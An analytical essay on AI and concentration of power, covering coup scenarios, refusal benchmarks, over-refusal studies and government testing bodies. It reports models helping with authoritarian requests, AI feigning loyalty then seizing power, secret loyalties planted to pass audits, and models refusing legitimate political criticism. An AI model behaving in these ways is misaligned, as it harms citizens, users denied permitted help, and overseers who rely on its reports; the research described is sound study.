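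*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone trying to take it. On this account, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation, and that dependence weakens in all of them at once as AI replaces people. A firm automates because its competitors have, a ministry automates to save money, and people spend more time with AI companions because they enjoy it. Each choice may be sensible, but together they leave humans with less influence. Companies that need few workers can also use their wealth to get the state to change the rules in their favour.

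This is a different danger from a coup. The executives and ministers might end up depending on AI for their own decisions, in which case no small group would be in charge either. Kulveit and colleagues therefore give good reason to expect human checks to weaken, but not much reason to expect one person to benefit. Military officers willing to disobey orders would also offer less protection, because nobody would give them an order to refuse.

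### Reasons to doubt the scenarios

Several AI developers still have similarly capable models. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on one difficult science test. Their lead over other developers has stayed small since then. Raschka calculated that open-weight models are three months behind the best public ones, so a small group is unlikely to have exclusive access to the most capable AI for now, unless the companies' unreleased models are much stronger than their public ones.

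The leading AI company's advantage could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research. If research moved ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace. Competition between companies also does less to prevent a coup by a president than one by a company. A president who wants an obedient civil service needs only a model that is good enough and follows orders, not the best in the world, and can threaten or take over companies that object.

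Armies also adopt new weapons slowly and have an obvious interest in testing any that might turn on them, which is a strong objection to scenarios in which robots soon replace most soldiers. Forethought replies that fear of a rival could lead to rushed purchases, and that successful coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions. Both points are fair, but a small robot force would still face a large human army. The plotter would have to convince that army that the fight was already over. Yoon failed to convince his own army of this, even though he was its lawful commander.

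Most powerful people have good reasons to resist a coup, and those in South Korea did so effectively. The court removed President Yoon in April 2025, and he received a life sentence in February 2026, which he has appealed. The next president who considers martial law will find it harder to recruit generals. But an officer who has already sent troops may see less reason to hold them back if he expects a long prison term either way. The people who resisted Yoon also knew what was happening because he announced martial law on television. They might not notice an AI system's secret loyalty, or a slow loss of tax revenue from workers, until much later.

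AI's ability to persuade people may also turn out to be limited. 80,000 Hours accepts that the limit could be quite low, since people may already be fairly good at resisting manipulation. OpenAI's investigators found that a Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister took a lot of resources even with AI. If persuasion stays difficult, a president couldn't use AI to win one landslide after another, and biased assistants would matter less. But limits on persuasion would do little to prevent the use of loyal AI in tax offices, police forces and armies, where it has to follow orders rather than change people's minds.

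Finally, plotters would have to trust their own AI, and developers can't yet be sure that a model has the goals they tried to give it. Forethought warns that a plotter could succeed with the help of AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and then lose power to it. That risk should deter a careful person, but people who try to overthrow governments aren't always careful, and human conspirators are unreliable too. A more immediate problem for a plotter is that the AI could recognise the plan and refuse to help.

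## Tests of whether AI models refuse to help people take power

President Yoon's martial law failed partly because colonels, military lawyers and police officers wouldn't do everything he told them to. If AI models take over such jobs, their refusals might protect a country in the same way. A model has no pension to lose, so it could even refuse more reliably than an official who knows an order is wrong but is afraid to object.

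Researchers can partly test whether AI models refuse to help people take power by sending them thousands of requests and measuring the refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines. Most of these tests resemble a conversation with a chatbot, so they provide less evidence about what a model would do inside a ministry, where it would have standing instructions and a long list of routine tasks.

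### What developers want from their models

Anthropic makes the same comparison with soldiers and officials in Claude's constitution, a document from January 2026 that sets out the values it tries to train into its models. The company wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person is using fair methods, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic also lists helping anyone seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society among a few things that Claude should never do, whatever its instructions.

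OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models to persecute people, carry out mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life.

Both companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so officials may get a model that follows somewhat different rules from the one the public can test.

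### How often models refuse

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. It used 576 requests for help changing who had power, in settings ranging from families and offices to governments, and 192 control requests that affected nobody's power but that a cautious model might still refuse. Another AI model judged the answers and counted one as a refusal only if it gave no substantial help. On 60 answers that people had also labelled, the judge matched the majority label 88% of the time.

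| What the user wants | Illustration | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | Become a minister's most trusted adviser | 3.1% |
| To remove someone else's power | Get a competitor's licence withdrawn | 14.5% |
| To take someone else's power | Win the licence that a competitor now holds | 23.6% |
| Something unrelated to power (control) | Learn how a type of scam works | 20.3% |

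The three kinds of power request ranked in the same order by refusal rate for all 24 models. The models also refused to help take power more often than adding the other two refusal rates would predict (3.1% + 14.5% = 17.6%).

A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a failure here. The requests mentioned no illegal methods, and a model that refused to help anyone compete for a job or a licence would be of little use. More encouragingly, models refused more often as the stakes rose. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society, while the control requests showed no such rise. However, models still gave at least some help with almost 59% of the requests that targeted a society.

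Models' average refusal rates on power requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%. Models that refused more power requests also tended to refuse more control requests, so much of the difference between models is probably due to general caution rather than a better understanding of power.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the user and the target different nationalities and then swapped them. Models were slightly more willing to help weaken the United States and its allies than to help weaken China and its allies. They favoured American users a little when nobody else would lose power. American and Chinese models showed the same pattern, which the researchers hadn't expected. But refusal rates for the two sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points, so nationality mattered far less than the choice of model.

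Models were more reluctant when the user claimed to be an AI agent instead of a person. When this claim changed the verdict on a power request, the new verdict was a refusal 71% to 76% of the time, depending on the kind of request. This reluctance could be useful in an automated tax office, where agents would pass work to one another. However, a model often can't tell who is really asking or whether they have permission. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. By contrast, the colonel who turned back Yoon's helicopters kept asking what the flights were for.

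*PowerBench* has other limits. Martorell and colleagues recorded only the first answer to a single request, so their results don't show how models respond to a user who keeps asking. They also switched off the models' reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching it on lowered the refusal rate on average. Officials who use reasoning models might therefore be refused less often than these results suggest.

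### The Dictatorship Eval

*The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), by Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy at Stanford, tests more openly authoritarian requests. Hall based his scenarios on the methods of past authoritarian governments and adapted some of them to AI companies. In these scenarios, the user might want to build a system of mass surveillance and repression, spread disinformation, hide a model's safety problems from inspectors, or search customer data for the company's critics.

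In March 2026, Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. The models resisted less when a request's purpose was less obvious.

By 20 July the test covered 20 models and used 103 scenarios that Hall had held back from developers. AI judges scored each answer out of five, and a model passed if it scored at least four, which meant that it had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* gives the overall results:

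| Developer | Share of scenarios resisted |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 91.3%; Opus 4.7: 88.3%; Opus 4.8: 86.4%; Opus 4.6: 83.5%; Sonnet 5: 83.5% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 91.3%; Llama 4 Maverick: 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3: 90.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 85.4%; GPT-5.5: 82.5%; GPT-5.4: 75.7% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 66.0%; Grok 4.3: 37.9%; Grok 4.20: 25.2% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 53.4% |
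| Z.ai | GLM 5.2: 46.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.7 Plus: 45.6%; Qwen 3.6 Plus: 38.8% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 11.7%; DeepSeek V3.2: 1.0% |

The scores suggest that developers can make models much more resistant if they want to. Grok went from 25.2% to 66.0% over three versions, and Meta's two models are at opposite ends of the table. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored almost as well as the best American models, so a developer's nationality doesn't determine how resistant its models are. But even Claude Fable 5 failed in nine of the 103 scenarios, and the results don't show how often any of these models would refuse legitimate government work.

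Anthropic has started using the test to train its models as well as to evaluate them, Hall wrote on his Substack, Free Systems, when the company released Opus 4.8. This is a good sign that outside research can influence a developer, but it makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model may learn to recognise the kind of scenario Hall writes without becoming more careful elsewhere. Hall therefore wants to add new scenarios and keep them secret. The scores of Opus 4.8 and its predecessor differ by only two of the 103 scenarios, too few to tell which model is better.

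### Refusals that protect governments

Besides refusing to help people gain power, models also refuse people who want to criticise the powerful. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, examined this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Britain, Chile and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

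The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, so they weren't breaking the criticised governments' domestic laws. Refusal rates again differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about restrictive places and 16% about permissive ones, while GPT-5.2 refused 24% and 23%. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about either group.

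Some refusals may have been sensible, because someone could be arrested for handing out a flyer criticising the Saudi crown prince. But Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand on the grounds that it couldn't violate lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarch a crime. The Oversight Board couldn't establish what caused the difference, which could be the training data, a deliberate restriction or a side effect of safety training. It warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal isn't reliable evidence.

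Two models appear in both this study and Hall's. DeepSeek V3.2 resisted 1% of Hall's authoritarian scenarios but refused 35% of requests to criticise governments that restrict speech. Llama 4 Maverick resisted none of the scenarios and refused 30% of the requests for criticism. This combination would suit an autocrat, even if nobody at either company intended it.

Chinese-developed models also seem to reflect their government's fear of collective action. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with political requests that differed only in the country. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse requests for help organising people than requests for help expressing an opinion, even if the aim was a peaceful rally in support of the government. This fits earlier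 research on Chinese censors, who often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets.

### Refusing to break unjust rules

People who resist a government often have to break rules, and most models are reluctant to help with that. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) named their paper *Blind Refusal* after models' tendency to refuse such requests without regard to whether the rule is defensible. They tested 18 model versions from seven families on 1,290 invented cases, such as a journalist trying to get round an authoritarian government's censorship. In most cases, the rule was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or made by someone with no right to make it, or the user had a good reason for an exception. A smaller group of cases with fair rules served as a control.

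The models refused 75.4% of requests to get round the bad rules (14,650 of 19,430). They distinguished between bad and fair rules to some extent, helping with 24.6% of requests to evade the bad ones and 4.2% of requests to evade the fair ones. They helped most often, 32.9% of the time, when whoever made the rule lacked legitimate authority. Being more permissive didn't solve the problem, since Grok 4 helped people evade 58.0% of the bad rules but also 33.5% of the fair ones.

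Danger explains only some of these refusals, since the models still refused 59.6% of requests to evade bad rules when helping required no hazardous knowledge. They often discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed before refusing, though human reviewers thought the AI judge overcounted these discussions. Chatbots have some reason to be cautious, because they can't check a user's story and almost anyone who wants to break a rule can call it unjust.

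Suppose a parliamentary aide in Seoul had asked a model how to get lawmakers past the police after Yoon declared martial law. Under his decree, the aide was technically asking for help to break the law. A model that refused to help with any rule-breaking would have refused the aide, which would have helped Yoon. If the same model also refused to help soldiers clear the chamber, that refusal would have hindered him.

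### Obeying the law when the government gives the order

The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose a more principled rule in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design AI agents that obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal instructions, even from the people they work for. They fear that agents would otherwise be "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever their users wanted them to. Their proposal would give AI agents legal duties without necessarily giving them rights. They think obeying the law is especially important for agents that do government work.

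The proposal has a big advantage over relying on a company's own values because legislatures and courts make the law. The Pentagon objected to letting Anthropic decide which lawful uses to allow, but it would have a harder time objecting to a model that refused only unlawful uses.

Current models don't follow the law very reliably, even in business. Aithos' *Claude Opus 4.8 still violates EU law, but less often than predecessors* reports that Opus 4.8 complied with EU law in 63% of test scenarios, compared with 54% for the best earlier model. For example, Opus 4.8 agreed to infer employees' emotions at work. These laws are written down and fairly specific, and nobody in the scenario has the authority to change them.

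A government's orders are harder to judge because its own lawyers can advise that they are legal. An AI agent calculating Robodebt's debts might have asked whether averaging income was lawful, and the department could have shown the agent the in-house legal opinion that it later gave the Ombudsman. Courts can also disagree, as they did over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.

A model has even less time to judge an order in an emergency. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled against Yoon four months after he declared martial law, but a model controlling helicopters would have had minutes to decide whether to obey. His order was easier than most to recognise as illegal, because the constitution lets martial law restrict the executive and the courts but doesn't mention the legislature. A more careful president might have kept parliament open and arrested enough members on plausible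 criminal charges to prevent a majority vote.

Developers would therefore have to decide how sure a model must be before it refuses. Suppose an agency gives its AI 100,000 orders a month, of which 100 are illegal. The model catches 90% of the illegal orders and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones:

- Illegal orders refused: 100 × 90% = 90
- Lawful orders refused: 99,900 × 1% = 999

About 92% of the refusals would be mistakes. Officials would soon ask for an override, with good reason. A model that refused only obviously illegal orders would make fewer mistaken refusals, but it would probably have let Robodebt through. Sending doubtful orders to a judge or an independent lawyer would be better than either approach, as long as the agency couldn't choose the reviewer.

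The law may also permit the abuse. A model that follows the law might well help American agencies analyse the phone locations they buy without a warrant. A leader with a loyal legislature can change the law before ordering the abuse. When existing law doesn't anticipate AI, Anthropic asks Claude to think about what checks and balances are meant to prevent. This could catch abuses that a purely legal rule would miss, but it relies more on the model's judgement and on the company that trained it.

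Hall gives a good argument against going far in that direction. An official who asks for help with "citizen engagement scoring" might be improving public services or building a system of repression, and the model often can't tell which. If models refused to help with anything that somebody could misuse, they would be no good for ordinary public administration, and private companies would be overruling elected governments. He thinks models should become better at recognising what they are helping to build, while democratic institutions decide when models should act on what they recognise.

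### Who could rewrite the rule

A president can't quickly change the consciences of several thousand officers, and dismissing the ones who might object is slow and conspicuous. Changing a model can be much easier. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes and found that a simple instruction from the operator, the organisation running the model, made 15 of them more authoritarian. The study tested the views in the models' answers, not what they would do with control of a police database, but it suggests that an agency might be able to change a model's attitude to authority without retraining it.

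A model's developer has even more control over what it will do. Anthropic says it uses a "helpful-only" version of its models, without any safeguards, in testing. Companies need such versions to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. But even if the public version refused to help with a coup, someone inside the company might have access to one that would help. Hall concluded on Free Systems that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get round a model's guardrails. An executive could also train a secret loyalty into a model and leave its ordinary refusals intact, so that it passed tests like these.

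Officials can also download an open-weight model that hardly ever refuses, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and retrain it to refuse even less often. They could still do this if every other developer's models refused to help in all of Hall's scenarios.

People who refuse an order can also testify about it later, as several of the officers who stalled Yoon did in court. If a model refuses, an official can delete the refusal and try again unless the system keeps a record. A law could require agencies to log refusals and any change to a model's instructions, and to store those logs where the officials giving the orders can't alter them. It could also require an evaluator independent of both the agency and the developer to test the version the agency uses.

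## Government testing of AI models in the United States, Britain and the EU

It is hard for a ministry that buys an AI model to find out whether the developer has hidden something in it, and for the public to find out what the ministry has asked for. An independent evaluator, a body that tests AI systems without answering to their developer or to the officials who use them, could help with both. The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a public body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. All three are separate from the developers, but each is part of its own government's executive.

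The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings CAISI's funds to about $15 million a year. By that article's count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

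The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers than its American and British counterparts, but perhaps too few people to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The study recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
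|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $15 million a year, including a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Too small for its duties, according to Pour Demain |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British institute's | The largest government testing team in the world | Growing; Pour Demain recommends 160 for general-purpose models by 2030 |
| Access to models | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it | Can demand it |
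| Legal authority over developers | None | None | Can investigate, order changes and impose fines |
| Independence from government | Staff informally report to the White House | Part of a ministry; its technology chief advises the prime minister | Part of the European Commission, which has no army or police force |
| Publication | Stopped for American models in June 2026 | Frequent, including its own mistakes | Guidance for developers, whose trade secrets it must protect |

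### CAISI's loss of influence

CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But it can't hire many people like him. Most federal salaries are capped at $195,200, though a few reach $250,600, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

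CAISI has had unstable leadership as well as money problems. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency is now acting director.

In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The pause doesn't seem to have covered Chinese models, which American agencies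 are the least likely to use. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June, and in July CAISI and the British institute published a joint test of Kimi K3.

The White House has also become more involved in CAISI's daily work. In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Some people think this could bring CAISI more of the money and attention it needs. Critics worry that the White House could change or bury CAISI's findings.

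### How the government held back three models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It gave prominent roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency (Budd, 2026). Its two main parts are voluntary. One is a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure share information about software flaws. The other is a framework under which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release.

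Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It used export controls, which let the government stop companies from supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every customer's nationality. Both models returned on 1 July.

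CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer reports that the outcome depended much more on a struggle between people with influence over the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, who both pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. Nobody making the decision had to consider advice from the government's technical experts.

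In the third case, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The company said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

### Is this a licensing system?

The June order expressly doesn't create a licensing system, under which a company would need the government's permission before selling a product. Just Security explains that the order couldn't lawfully have created one, because the president would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress. Courts would soon have blocked a licensing system that lacked statutory authority.

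Many commentators nevertheless call the result licensing in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) both use the phrase "de facto". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly argues that the order set up involuntary approval from the start.

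Their reasoning is persuasive. A developer that refuses early access now knows that the Commerce Department can pull its model after launch, when customers already depend on it, so asking before launch is much safer. Export controls also rest on a statute, so the administration can get much of the effect of licensing without asking Congress for a licensing law.

The government has a serious security case for delaying the public release of some models. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, while the next best model finished 16 steps on average. When a developer releases such a model to everyone, criminals get it on the same day as the people who defend hospitals and power stations. Delaying the public release by a few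 weeks gives defenders time to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

That argument supports early testing and sometimes a delayed release. It is a weaker justification for how officials treated Anthropic, since they acted after launch and without published criteria. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration wasn't very worried about the model and wanted to hurt a company it had already fought over military contracts. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against this, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon. But OpenAI only had to stage its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw its model. Without published rules or test results, outsiders can't tell whether this difference reflected the models' danger or the government's opinion of the companies.

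Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order contains the beginnings of a workable system but should have been mandatory. A binding law with public criteria would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, because a company could take them to court for misapplying it.

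The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, raises the concern most relevant to power concentration, which is that officials who must approve a model before it can earn revenue can demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a model performs well in security tests but often refuses to build profiles of protesters from purchased phone locations. An official reviewing it mentions that the refusals are a problem for several agencies. The developer stands to make billions of dollars from the launch, so it retrains the model and gets approval. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but under a secret process the public could not find out if it did.

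### What the administration hasn't published

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It didn't release the text, the measures it would use to test models, or the date when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

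Conner lists questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers, who has a copy, and whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The last could matter a great deal to Britain, because if the US government told American developers not to give the AI Security Institute early access, the institute would have no legal means of getting it.

In September Trump also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars and publish the results. CAISI provides no such results to help a city council choose an American chatbot.

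### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Three major proposals would replace this arrangement with a statute, but none has passed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI laws, described in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

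| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some unintended harm, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |
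| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

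The state laws are progress, especially California's protection for whistleblowers and the Illinois audits. But their penalties can be tiny for large AI companies. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Developers are likely to worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits than about the fines.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given that the British institute's tests went from a first completed network attack to a much harder one in eight months. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law, making it harder for a later administration to abolish. It would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million because a House budget rule stopped the bill's supporters from asking for more. Jay Obernolte, a Republican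 congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

All these measures deal mainly with developers. A company could publish its safety framework, pass its audit and get federal approval, and an agency could still use its model to watch people. The three larger bills would also put the new regulator in the department that already controls AI exports and whose head the president appoints. They would give the government much more capacity, but little more independence from the White House.

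### What the British institute found

The AI Security Institute's test of two OpenAI models shows what a government can learn if it hires skilled staff. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to find out whether a model could break in without human help. Many such tests include a deliberate weakness for the model to discover. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy's designers reviewed its design for security and deliberately left no way in. A model could therefore succeed only by finding something they had missed.

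The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family of models that the American government had held back in June, never succeeded.

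The test made the attack easier than a real one in three ways. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An ordinary customer therefore couldn't expect the same results from the public version. But switching off the safeguards was the right way to measure what the models can do, because anyone who stole a model could switch them off too. A researcher with a normal subscription couldn't have run this test.

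Other parts of the British government can use the findings. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the harder tests, told organisations to reassess their defences, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses but mention none found by CAISI.

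However, the institute couldn't have kept GPT-6.2 Astra off the market, and OpenAI had already released the model when it published the results on 1 December. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It can't demand access to a model, inspect training data without permission, or make a company fix a flaw. Developers cooperate because they get free expert testing and some credibility. They would have less reason to cooperate if the institute often embarrassed them, which puts some pressure on it to be tactful.

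The institute can be frank about its own failures, unlike the Australian officials who misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, then resumed most of the paused tests around the end of September. A public body that tests dangerous systems can itself cause harm, so other governments copying the institute would need to copy these precautions too.

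The institute's choice of subjects is a bigger limitation for the risks of surveillance and coups. Its published work covers hacking, biology, persuasion, and models that deceive their users. None of its blog titles up to October 2026 refers to officials using AI to watch citizens or seize power. The institute works for a ministry and has close ties to the intelligence services, whose former AI chief became its interim director in 2025. These links help it understand national security but make it an awkward choice to investigate how those services use AI.

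### The EU's powers

The EU doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. Under its AI Act, companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. An investigation could go like this:

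1. The AI Office demands documents from the developer.
2. If they don't settle the matter, it obtains access to the model and tests it.
3. It requires the developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to withdraw the model from the EU.
4. The Commission fines a developer that broke the rules, up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a developer at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. That is a far more serious threat than a fine in New York, which would equal eight minutes' revenue.

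These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how boldly the Commission will use them. It has been willing to investigate large companies under other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a case against X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot. But the AI Office has to examine models whose developers have far more money and computing power than it does, and its right to demand access is of little use without staff who know what to look for.

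The EU has also postponed the part of the law that would have helped most in a case like the Dutch benefits scandal. The act classes many AI systems as "high-risk", including ones that authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits and some that police use to assess people. Providers and users of these systems will have duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

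The Commission's original proposal linked the delay to whether technical standards, and the organisations that check products against them, were ready. This was a practical reason, because companies can't easily comply with a duty to be "accurate" before anyone has agreed how to measure accuracy. The delay is still a clear case of cultural lag, because the EU passed the act in 2024 and the rules for welfare and police systems will start more than three years later, if lawmakers don't postpone them again.

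National authorities will have to enforce most of those rules, since the AI Office deals mainly with general-purpose models. EU governments were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Some countries are better prepared, such as the Netherlands, whose data protection authority already coordinates the oversight of algorithms. Others have to recruit specialists in competition with AI companies and the Commission. Authorities could therefore inspect a surveillance system much more closely in one EU country than in another.

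Even a well-staffed authority couldn't examine AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the act doesn't apply to it. If a spy agency used a language model to read a million people's messages, national courts and intelligence watchdogs would have to deal with it under other laws.

### Who would test for loyalty to the president?

Secret loyalties are among the hardest things for evaluators to find in an AI model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors who could examine the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) succeeded. A team that could only ask the model questions failed, and most outside auditors have only that level of access.

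The foundation points out a conflict of interest, because every American agency able to test a frontier model for hidden loyalties belongs to the executive branch. These agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to the developer, since either could harm the government, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president, who would benefit from it and can fire the people in charge.

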